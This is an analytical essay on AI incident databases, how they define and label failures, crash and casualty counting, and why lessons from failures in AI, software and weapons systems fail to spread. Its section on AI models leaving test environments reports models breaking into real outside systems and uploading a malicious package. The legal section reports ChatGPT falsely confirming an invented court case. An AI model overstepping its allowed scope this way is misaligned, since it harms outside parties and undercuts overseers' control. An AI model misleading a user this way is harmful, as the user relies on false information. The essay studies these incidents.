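Even the sources that include near misses don't include all of them. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to record near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. An event counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The robot's engineers might still want to investigate the same fault in both cases.

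If the car in Tempe had missed Elaine Herzberg by a few inches and the public had heard about it, both repositories could have counted the event. The OECD would not have called it an incident, because its monitor classifies potential harms separately as "hazards," according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The EU's definition would not have covered it. If the Volvo's factory-installed automatic braking had been switched on and stopped the car, editors at the AI Incident Database would have had to decide whether the braking was an outside factor or a built-in safeguard.

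Researchers can't reliably match the OECD's definition by removing near misses from the AI Incident Database, because the news reports behind an entry often don't show whether anyone came to harm. In an early round of coding, the AI Incident Database listed 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

### What counts as one incident

The two repositories also overlap. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 905 in AIAAIC in May 2024. The combined total of 1,562 counts some events twice. AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database.

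Finding the duplicates is slow because the databases have only six fields in common: an identifier, a title, a description, the date, the developer and the deployer (the organization using the system). They share no field for the cause. Some AIAAIC entries would also not count as incidents under another source's definition. For example, Agarwal and Nene judged that an entry about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions did not meet the OECD's definition.

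Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) merged the two by hand for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and kept the 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and they considered its definition of an incident too broad. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same definition as relatively narrow. Both descriptions can be right, since the OECD excludes near misses but accepts a "series of events," whereas Li and colleagues wanted single events.

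Sources also count repeated failures differently, which makes totals even harder to compare. The AI Incident Database has a single entry called "A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes," while NHTSA's data counts each of nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes involving driver assistance separately. In a combined file, one row would represent a series of crashes and another would represent a single crash.

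Atherton and McGregor call a later event a "variant" if it involves the same system and has similar causes and harms. Editors may create a separate incident if grouping the events would hide something important. Grouping suits readers looking for different kinds of failure. It is less suitable for studying whether organizations learn, because that requires counting how often the same failure happens again.

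Changes in the totals may also reflect changes in who is reporting. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half the incidents in the AI Incident Database. If those four had less spare time one year, the database could record fewer new incidents even if AI systems became no safer.

### One crash, four sets of labels

Two sources that agree on a list of events still need to describe those events in the same way. A taxonomy is a set of categories for doing so. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, each covering either causes or harms.

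The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy of causes has labels for what the system was meant to do, what technology it used and what technical fault contributed to the failure. A second taxonomy of causes, from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

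The AI Harm Framework, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. According to CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, users have to adapt the framework to their own data before applying it, so two organizations using it could still produce incompatible records. MIT's other taxonomy sorts cases into seven domains, such as privacy and misinformation, with 24 subdomains.

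The Tempe crash is *Incident 4* in the AI Incident Database. A machine assigned the MIT labels below, which come from that record. The GMF and CSET labels are illustrative and based on the published categories.

| Taxonomy | Labels for the Tempe crash | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: autonomous driving. Technology: visual object detection. Failure: generalization failure | The erased tracking history, the one-second pause before braking, the inattentive operator |
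| MIT causal | Cause: AI. Unintentional. After deployment | Uber's decisions, the operator's role, the fact that this was a test vehicle |
| CSET | Tangible harm that occurred, to physical health or safety | Everything about the cause |
| MIT domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations: lack of capability or robustness | Which capability was lacking, and why |

None of these labels would lead an engineer to check whether reclassifying an object erases its history, and some could mislead. MIT's taxonomy lists AI as the main cause, whereas the first cause in the NTSB's formal finding is the operator's failure to watch the road. A study based on MIT's labels would count the Tempe crash as a machine failure, while one based on the NTSB's finding could count it as human error.

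The reports attached to an entry can supply the missing detail, but they don't all agree. The Tempe record includes 25 reports. An early one from Quartz wrongly places Herzberg at a crosswalk, which would hide part of the fault. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported from the investigators' documents that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers. A coder who read only the Quartz report might choose a different technical cause from one who read the later article.

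Coders often have to guess at causes because news stories contain little engineering detail. GMF therefore marks each label as "known" or "potential." In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor used expert annotators to code about 12 percent of the database, and roughly half of the labels were "known" and half "potential."

They demonstrate the method on a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his post, turning "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew. The annotators could easily tell from news reports that the system's goal was translation. To work out the cause, they also looked at earlier translation failures in the database and drew on expert knowledge of how such systems fail. They attributed the failure to limited training data and distributional bias,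 meaning that the data represented some kinds of language poorly.

Annotators can reasonably use past cases to guess the causes of new ones, but this creates a risk for anyone who later counts the labels, because an early mistake can spread. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* lists distributional bias as a known cause of 39 incidents and a potential cause of 25. A researcher who ignored the difference would treat guesses as findings in more than a third of these labels.

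### Do coders agree with each other?

If two people would label the same incident differently, combining their records mixes differences between coders with differences between incidents. The usual way to test this is to have both label the same cases independently and calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

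If two coders agree on 70 of 100 cases and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, or 40 percent of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label. Under MIT's taxonomy, the AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. Two coders who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree about half the time (0.57² + 0.42² + 0.01² ≈ 0.50). Agreement on 70 percent of cases would therefore be only about 20 percentage points above chance.

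When most cases get the same label, coders can often agree by chance. If two coders each mark 90 percent of cases as unintentional, they should agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement on 85 percent would then give a kappa of only about 0.17.

The evidence on how often coders agree about AI incidents is mostly indirect. Li and colleagues had two authors practice on a tenth of their incidents, code the rest independently, and then resolve every disagreement by discussion. This probably improved the labels, but the dataset contains only the agreed answers, so it doesn't show how often another pair of coders would have chosen differently. When a report did not establish whether anyone came to harm, the two coders imagined the worst case and coded that, though another team could reasonably have chosen "unclear."

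The AI Incident Database also publishes one CSET annotator's labels separately. If it published separate labels from two annotators who had coded the same incidents, anyone could calculate kappa for each field. Kappa should be high for fields such as the date and is likely to be lower for those that require a judgment about cause.

Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between coders as a sign that the incident is hard to diagnose, but vague categories may also cause it. One test would be to have coders classify well-documented failures. If they still disagreed about the Tempe crash after reading the NTSB's report, vague categories would probably be the cause.

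A high kappa means that coders agree on a label, but the label may still not be useful. Two coders could agree every time that the Tempe crash showed a "lack of capability or robustness", and another developer still wouldn't know what to fix.

### Crash reports before and after June 2025

Crash data can be hard to combine even when one agency collects it all on one form. NHTSA publishes automated driving and driver assistance crashes in separate files with different reporting thresholds, and puts crashes in a third file if the company did not report which type of system was engaged.

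Driver-assistance and automated-driving crashes have had different reporting rules for towed cars since June 16, 2025. Before then, companies had to report a driver-assistance crash if the car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) explains that they no longer do, unless the crash meets another of the order's criteria, such as a deployed airbag. Towing still makes an automated-driving crash reportable. If a robotaxi and a car using driver assistance both slide into a ditch and need towing, but nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys, only the robotaxi's crash appears in the data.

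The change also breaks comparisons over time. Suppose companies were reporting 100 driver-assistance crashes a month, 20 of them only because a vehicle was towed. Under the new rule they would report 80, although the roads were no safer. If every kind of crash then became 10 percent more common, they would report 88, and a chart covering both periods would still show a 12 percent fall.

Other changes took effect on the same day. Minor crashes of automated driving systems now have to be reported only if property damage exceeds a threshold. Usually only one company now reports each crash, where several often had to before, so the number of reports could fall even if the number of crashes did not. NHTSA's charts now classify crashes by which system was engaged, rather than by whether the car was equipped with automated driving. This correction was overdue because companies had sometimes confused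 the two types of system, but it makes the older figures harder to compare with the new ones.

Researchers can make the series more consistent by keeping only crashes that were reportable under both versions, such as those in which an airbag deployed. But this would exclude less serious crashes, which are more numerous and may reveal a fault before it kills someone.

Separating the two types of system makes sense for a regulator, because a human is supposed to supervise one and not necessarily the other. But some lessons apply to both. The Uber operator in Tempe and the Tesla driver in the 2016 truck crash both relied too heavily on the automation, yet the current categories would put their crashes in different files.

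### Counting deaths in Yemen

Military records are also hard to combine because sources differ in how much evidence they require before counting a death. From March 15 to May 6, 2025, the United States bombed Yemen's Houthi movement in Operation Rough Rider. *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (Finley, 2026) reports that a Pentagon review counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in three strikes.

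Outside groups reached higher totals for the campaign. Researchers at Costs of War put the toll at 208 killed and 341 injured, using site visits by the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights. Airwars counted at least 224 deaths, according to Middle East Eye (2025), and the Yemen Data Project at least 238.

The Pentagon included strikes it judged "more likely than not" to have harmed civilians, based on US intelligence, images and public reporting. Airwars starts from public claims, many from local and social media, and grades the evidence. Airwars' *Methodology* calls an incident "fair" if at least two credible sources report it and a military was probably active nearby, and "weak" if there is only one source. An incident becomes "confirmed" only when a military accepts responsibility, so an admission by the Pentagon can change the grade even if it contains no new evidence about who died.

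A cutoff such as "more likely than not" can make a total too low or too high. Suppose ten reports each allege that a strike killed ten civilians, and each has a 40 percent chance of being true. A military using this standard would count no deaths, though the expected number is 40. If each report had a 60 percent chance of being true, the military would count 100 deaths, though the expected number would be 60.

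The counts for one strike suggest that the standards may matter less for a large, well-documented attack. The Pentagon counted 80 dead at the port of Ras Isa. For what appears to be the same strike, Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* gives 84 to 90 dead and names 89 victims. The two campaign totals differ by at least 71, so most of the gap must come from other strikes, including any that Airwars counted and the Pentagon did not.

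Even Airwars's own grades don't always mean the same thing. In Gaza, sources rarely say explicitly that Israel carried out a strike, because they assume it. Airwars therefore grades a credible incident there as "fair" if a single source mentions who was responsible. A researcher who compared the number of "fair" incidents in Gaza and Yemen would be comparing incidents graded by different standards.

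Counts also depend on who is classified as a civilian. Many fighters in Iraq and Syria wore no uniform and fought only part of the time. According to The Conversation, a military could treat such a person as a legitimate target while Airwars recorded a civilian death. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's civilian death total for 2025 also leaves out everyone killed in US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

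Comparing records one strike at a time would avoid some of these problems, but it requires knowing that two records describe the same strike. In Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition used "strike" for anything from one bomb on one vehicle to dozens of bombs on a compound. It generally gave only the largest town in the province as the location, while Airwars tries to find the exact place. The coalition sometimes asked Airwars for coordinates, but Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (2022) describes documents showing that the military often ignored the incidents Airwars had helped it identify.

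### When several taxonomies are useful

Sidhu and colleagues argue that multiple taxonomies are less of a problem than multiple definitions. Legal definitions determine what companies must report, so conflicts between them cause trouble. Taxonomies can coexist because people use them for different purposes. A hospital regulator may want to know who was hurt, while a software developer wants to know what broke, and a single set of categories would probably serve both badly.

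I think this defense is right in principle, but current records often don't meet its conditions. The labels have to be attached to the same incidents, because someone who wants to know which technical faults most often injure people needs both a cause and a harm for each case. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the taxonomies covers the whole AI Incident Database, which had more than 1,200 incidents by 2025, according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). If one taxonomy covered a random 30 percent of these and another a random 20 percent, only about 72 incidents would have both kinds of label, too few to say much about any particular fault.

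The defense also doesn't help when two sources conflict, as MIT's labels and the NTSB's findings do on the main cause of the Tempe crash. Labels from one set can be translated into another only if the second set is more general. A computer could convert "erased tracking history" into "lack of capability or robustness," but nobody could recover the fault from the general label.

Several taxonomies can work if the original account of each incident is kept, because people can then label the incident again when they have a new question. They will need to do this as categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. The AI Incident Database asks editors to preserve the full text of each report, which is why it could add MIT's labels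 to a crash from 2018. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can relabel a driver-assistance crash in this way if Tesla has withheld the narrative.

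## Do lessons spread when a failure is public?

Organizations repeat failures even when everyone can read about them. People still file court papers with citations that AI invented, and robotaxis still get in the way of ambulances, years after the first cases made the news. This suggests that secrecy isn't the main barrier. Public records help only if they explain the failure and somebody uses the explanation.

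### What the repositories hold

The founders of the AI Incident Database wanted it to do for AI what shared accident records had done for aviation. The number of incidents in the database grew 42 percent in about a year. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports on March 10, 2025. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports for March 2026.

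Each record has a title, a short description, a date, the system involved, the organization that used it and the people it harmed or nearly harmed. Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill in these basic fields reliably. Most records lack the optional labels for causes and harms, so an engineer can search for robotaxi incidents but can't reliably find every incident with a particular cause.

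Almost everything in the database comes from news stories, nearly all in English. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and only a small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the database. One person who had submitted many reports told Richards and colleagues that the search for stories about an incident usually ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting or when time ran out.

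News stories rarely explain how software failed, and summaries of them explain even less. OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026) is an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-written summary. The summary reports that driverless cars blocked ambulances and fire trucks and that the regulator demanded urgent fixes. A developer would learn that the problem exists, but not whether the cars failed to detect the emergency vehicles or detected them and responded wrongly.

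A much smaller collection, the AI Vulnerability Database, comes closer to what an engineer needs. One report describes a language model that gave biased results when rating the sentiment of a neutral sentence, "This film was filmed in [country]." Anyone can try the same sentence on another model. But Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the database's website, and just two reports were from after 2023.

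The AI Incident Database is meant for product managers, risk officers and engineers, but the uses that Richards and colleagues describe are mostly academic. Researchers have used it to classify software bugs and other failures, and one university course used it to teach students about the harm AI can do, which left them with a greater sense of urgency. None of this shows that a developer has changed a product because of an entry, though a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

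### How developers respond

Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to fill the technical gap by tagging official responses, in which a developer or user of the system acknowledges the incident. Ideally, a response also explains what happened and how the organization will prevent it from happening again.

Richards and colleagues examined all 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, which concerned 48 incidents. Only five met the database's own definition of a response. Many of the others recorded what victims, campaigners or politicians had said. In some, a company answered a journalist's question by blaming someone else. For example, after a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a company spokesperson said that customers could tailor it to their own practice.

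The five genuine responses weren't much more useful to engineers. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a security company's report on a robot that hit a toddler in a shopping center. The organizations promised to learn and improve, but none gave enough technical detail for others to do the same. No developer appears to have submitted a response directly.

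Companies weren't much more likely to respond when it was clear who was responsible. The same company had both built and used the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those tagged as having a response. That gap could easily be chance, since the second group had 48 incidents, and the tags were unreliable. The figures still don't support the idea that publicity alone makes a company explain itself.

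Richards and colleagues argue that the database is more useful for studying how society reacts to failures. Their main example is a New Jersey high school where students circulated fake nude images of classmates in 2023. Parents organized, a student and her mother lobbied in Washington, the state committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Nobody had identified the developer of the software, but lawmakers could act on the lesson without the technical explanation an engineer usually needs to fix a fault.

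Some software companies publish detailed accounts of their failures. Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, analyzed 13 reports on service failures from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack. The reports contained 50 lessons, 29 of them with at least one planned action. The companies may have recorded other actions elsewhere, and they may not have carried out all the actions they planned.

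The study also shows that a lesson can be too vague to use. After a configuration change caused a failure that affected millions of users, engineers at a large technology company wrote down the lesson "configuration is code." They later debated its meaning over lunch. The company had fixed the specific faults, but configuration changes kept causing new failures.

### Invented citations in court

Few AI failures have been as widely publicized, or as simple to remedy, as the invented legal citation. In 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it answered yes. That June, a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

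The legal profession reacted quickly. Within days of the first news stories, a federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked any text written by AI. The American Bar Association issued guidance in 2024 on lawyers' duty to review what these tools produce.

The failures continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions dealing with AI-invented material. The list passed 500 cases in the autumn of 2025, when he was finding two or three new ones a day, up from about two a week early that year.

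The *Mata* decision is public and anyone can understand it, so secrecy can't explain this. The remedy takes no technical skill either, because a lawyer only has to look up each case before citing it. One difficulty is that this lesson has to reach everyone who might file a court document, whereas a lesson about path prediction has to reach only a few dozen engineering teams. Many of the people on Charlotin's list had no lawyer and may never have heard of *Mata*.

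Some lawyers who had probably heard of *Mata* may have thought it didn't apply to them. In a 2025 case in Wyoming, lawyers including two from one of the largest US injury firms cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The citations came from the firm's own AI tool. A lawyer who takes the lesson of *Mata* to be "don't trust ChatGPT" could easily trust a different AI tool.

### Driverless cars and emergency crews

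In August 2023, San Francisco officials described a different failure in detail at a public meeting that Cruise and Waymo attended. They presented almost 600 incidents reported since driverless service began, and thought these were only a fraction of the total (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023, *CPUC Status Conference*). The fire department had written about 50 reports that year of cars interfering with its work, including by blocking fire engines, driving into the middle of an operation, and coming into contact with or narrowly missing crews and equipment.

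Kerr (2023) reported that Cruise and Waymo acknowledged the incidents but did not directly explain why their technology behaved this way. Both told the city that their remote staff had made mistakes in some of the incidents the city reviewed with them. Waymo also said at the meeting that it had trained 2,500 emergency workers, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments. The city replied that the training did not address the current problems and that attending a separate course for each company was a burden.

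Almost three years later, officials were still describing similar problems. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports on a private meeting with federal regulators in March 2026. One of the speakers was Nicole Jones of the San Francisco police, who had also helped present the city's complaints in 2023. In July the US regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. The city's requests from 2023 closely match the complaints from 2026:

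| What San Francisco asked for in 2023 | What officials reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better detection of caution tape, cones and wires | Cars failed to recognize traffic cones, flares, flashing lights, smoke and fire |
| Faster creation of no-go zones around emergencies | Cars drove directly into active emergency scenes |
| Quicker communication with remote staff | Police had to put their heads inside robotaxis to talk to remote operators |

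The most serious recent case came during a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in early 2026, when a Waymo picking up a passenger nearby blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, according to Axios (2026). The AI Incident Database's record of the event is built from local news stories. In one, city officials count as many as five Waymos that blocked emergency workers. Another reports that Waymo would not attend a city committee meeting on safety, and neither headline includes technical details that an engineer could test.

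The harm is also disputed. A spokesperson for the area's ambulance service told The Texas Tribune that crews had prepared for stopped driverless cars and had dealt with one quickly, without a significant impact on patient care.

This case is only partly about lessons failing to pass between companies. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, and Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target of the July letter. Waymo had the opportunity to learn because it heard the complaints in person in 2023, so the explanation must be how much it prioritized the problem or how hard the problem is to solve.

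Emergency scenes are probably hard for a self-driving car to handle, because no single correction will prepare it for every arrangement of hoses, flares and gesturing police officers, whereas looking up a citation works every time. In its letter, NHTSA rejects the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases." They are certainly common enough in a large city for a developer to plan for them, but individual scenes can still be difficult to interpret.

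The difficulty seems to extend beyond emergencies. Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In each of these situations, temporary signals override the usual rules of the road.

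Regulators had also been slow to turn the complaints into requirements. In 2023 California set no standard for how often driverless cars could obstruct emergency crews. NHTSA's July letter called for meetings with developers by the end of the month, but Axios noted that the agency had not opened a formal investigation into the problem. The agency is now developing tests of how driverless cars behave on the road and hopes to finalize them before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has also begun drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017. A test that every company must pass would spread the lesson even to companies that had ignored what happened in San Francisco.

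### AI models that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed a failure related mainly to how they ran their tests. Companies often measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack imitation computer systems. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests.

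Anthropic published an assessment in September that identified two causes. First, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Second, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

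Meta and Google confirmed similar events. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Other companies could use one lesson from Anthropic's disclosure without knowing how Claude works. Before a test begins, someone should check from inside the test environment that it can't reach the internet, and nobody should rely on the model to notice if it can. This would have helped Meta or Google only if their tests had the same weakness and took place after July 30. The news reports give the dates of the announcements, which may have come long after the incidents.

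The disclosures may also have led other companies to search their own records for similar incidents, which they had good reason to do. If Meta or Google did this, part of the lesson spread, even though the longer list of public failures made the problem look worse.

### Why repetition alone proves little

The number of failures can rise even while organizations are learning, because it also depends on exposure, meaning how many chances the systems had to fail. If incidents double while use grows tenfold, the rate of incidents per use falls by 80 percent.

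Exposure data is missing for all three failures. Nobody knows how many court documents people write with AI, so 500 invented-citation cases could be a large or tiny share of them. The AI companies' disclosures would be easier to judge if we knew how many tests the companies had run.

Driverless cars have become more common. In August 2023, nearly 500 self-driving cars used San Francisco's streets each day, some with safety drivers, and Cruise had driven about 3 million miles in all. By early 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles in ten cities and was driving more than 4 million miles a week. The total number of times its cars obstructed an ambulance could have risen even if they had become much less likely to do so per mile.

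Miles may be the wrong measure, however, because a car can obstruct an emergency crew only if it meets one. Suppose a company drives ten times as many miles as before, mostly in quiet suburbs, and meets only twice as many emergency crews. If its cars also obstruct twice as many crews, obstructions per mile have fallen by 80 percent, but the cars are no better at handling emergencies.

Neither figure is easy to obtain. In 2023 Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars impeded emergency crews, and Nicholson and colleagues complained that California's regulators collected no data on it. Federal crash reports don't supply the missing data, because a robotaxi can block an ambulance without crashing.

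Publicity also distorts counts of failures. Since *Mata*, judges and opposing lawyers have had more reason to check citations, so they probably catch a larger share of the invented ones. A fire department that introduces a form for reporting robotaxi problems will have more reports than one that doesn't, even if the cars behave the same way in both places.

A falling failure rate would not prove that lessons had spread, since invented citations, for example, could become rarer because newer AI models make fewer of them. Researchers could test this more directly by asking law firms whether they require someone to look up every citation, or by putting several companies' cars through the same simulated emergency.

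The number of failures matters to the public regardless of the rate. The regulator can reasonably demand that Waymo stop obstructing ambulances without proving that the company has failed to learn. But the number doesn't show whether Waymo ignored San Francisco's advice or followed it and then expanded faster than its software improved.

### Lessons ignored inside one organization

In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these problems by asking software engineers what they do with lessons. They interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research center. The department supports about 15 space missions. Lessons ought to spread easily there, because trade secrecy and lawsuits shouldn't stop the engineers from learning from one another, and a failure in orbit can be very expensive.

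Lessons mostly didn't spread. All ten engineers had seen the same kinds of problem recur, and none described a formal process for learning from failures. One said the team studied a problem to fix it, not to "retrieve some knowledge out of it." Eight said recording a lesson was up to the individual, and half said lessons went unrecorded.

The lessons that engineers did write down were hard to find. They were scattered across a bug tracker, a wiki, meeting notes, team chats and scientific papers. One engineer said you usually couldn't find a wiki page unless somebody gave you the link. Another said hardly anyone checked the notes, even though recurring problems appeared in them.

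In practice, people went to a colleague for help, and everyone named the same senior engineer. That engineer recalled a distressed project manager phoning to say that a satellite would not start and nothing worked. The engineer recognized the fault because the department had fixed it three months earlier.

The same engineer described a questionnaire for discussing what had gone wrong and whether it could happen again. No other interviewee mentioned it. The engineer admitted that people didn't use it as they should and that nobody could force them to.

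All ten said they lacked time. They combined programming with research and project management, and the money for a project often ran out before anyone could review it. Several also thought that coding standards, testing and review by colleagues already prevented repeated failures, so they saw less need to study past ones. The center's software guidelines were 150 to 200 pages long, and even the engineers who valued them seldom consulted them.

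The center's hardware teams seemed to do better. Some interviewees said these teams kept a record of typical faults, because hardware mistakes cost much more to correct. The software engineers could send an update, though one pointed out that approval for an update to equipment on the space station could take six months to a year. If the interviewees are right about the hardware teams, people in the same organization make more effort to remember failures that are expensive to repeat.

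Interviews with ten people at one center can't show how common these habits are. Two of the ten also co-wrote the study, though they did not help analyze the interviews. But five engineers in defense, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry gave Anandayuvaraj and colleagues similar accounts. One said that several investigations had found the same root cause and that the company had never made fixing it a priority.

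The center did have some successes. When one problem kept returning, a team wrote and shared a short guide on what to do and what to avoid. An engineer there said the problem stopped because people who joined later followed its instructions.

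## Why do lessons get lost between generations of a system?

An organization can fix a fault, remember the fix for years and still repeat the failure in its next product. When the hardware, software or trained models change between generations, designers may remove a part without knowing what it prevented, or keep one that relied on conditions that no longer hold. Some of the best-documented cases are decades old and involve ordinary software.

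### A safeguard that hid a fault

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examined six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 that killed or seriously injured patients. In Tyler, Texas, where two patients died, an operator selected the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry so quickly that part of the software missed the change.

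The Therac-20, an earlier model, contained the same error as the Therac-25. *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the Therac-20's hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop a machine from operating with unsafe settings, limited the error's effects. The Therac-25's designers left out some of these interlocks and relied on software instead.

The error had already shown signs at a Chicago treatment center, where the Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever new students started using it. Because the interlocks prevented potential overdoses, the error was only a minor nuisance. A physicist at the center did not work out until after the Tyler accidents that the students' unusual ways of editing entries were triggering it.

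A machine's good safety record with a safeguard in place is weak evidence that it will be safe without one. Suppose software produces a dangerous setting once in 10,000 treatments, and an interlock catches 999 of every 1,000. There would be one accident in 10 million treatments. If the next model keeps the software but drops the interlock, there would be one in 10,000. Before removing a safeguard, designers need to know how often it has operated, which they can't learn from accident records.

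Keeping a hardware backup may not be enough either. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, that software often controls the backups that remain.

### Reused software and its assumptions

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), the rocket lost all guidance information 37 seconds after its main engine ignited.

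The software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that couldn't hold values above 32,767. The number never grew that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster. The conversion failed and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had already failed in the same way.

Engineers on Ariane 4 protected four of seven vulnerable values and left three unprotected to save computing capacity, reasoning that those three could not grow too large. The inquiry found no explanation of this decision in the code. An engineer reading the code for Ariane 5 would have seen that checks were missing, but not the assumption that had made it safe to omit them on Ariane 4.

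The inquiry also found that the extensive tests before launch had not adequately covered the guidance system. Testing the old guidance system on the new flight path would probably have revealed the fault on the ground. Furniss reported in Flight International that the inquiry made 14 recommendations, including a critical review of all the software and better tests under simulated launch conditions. The resulting measures could cost up to $320 million.

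The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, inherited an assumption in a similar way. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer explaining that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept enormous risks. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and the computer is much more likely to misidentify something.

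### A fix that existed in only one version

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Army had already fixed the software fault responsible, but the corrected version had not reached Dhahran.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the error to a loss of precision when Patriot converted its count of tenths of a second for use in calculations. The error grew the longer the system ran, shifting the area the radar searched away from where the missile would be. The shift was 55 meters after eight hours and 687 meters after 100 hours.

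The designers expected Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, the Army left batteries in fixed positions, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

Israeli data gave the Army a warning two weeks before the attack. It showed that the area the radar searched had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system would lose its target at 50 percent, so simple arithmetic gave a limit of about 20 hours:

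8 hours × (50 / 20) = 20 hours

Army officials corrected the software but didn't use the data to work out this limit, because they assumed nobody ran the system that long. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system reset its clock and took no more than 90 seconds, so a message telling crews to restart every few hours could have protected Dhahran until the new software arrived, which was the day after the attack.

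### What the Army carried forward

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had misclassified both planes as missiles. This was a different fault from the clock error, but the Army had received warnings about it too.

| Finding | What the Army did with it |
|---|---|
| 1991: the clock error grew with running time | Corrected the software and later ran an endurance test |
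| 1991: anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in automatic mode | Continued to rely on automatic mode, and cut crews' training and experience |
| Before 2003: equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly in exercises | Had not fixed it by the 2003 war |
| 2003: the system can misidentify aircraft | Added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system |
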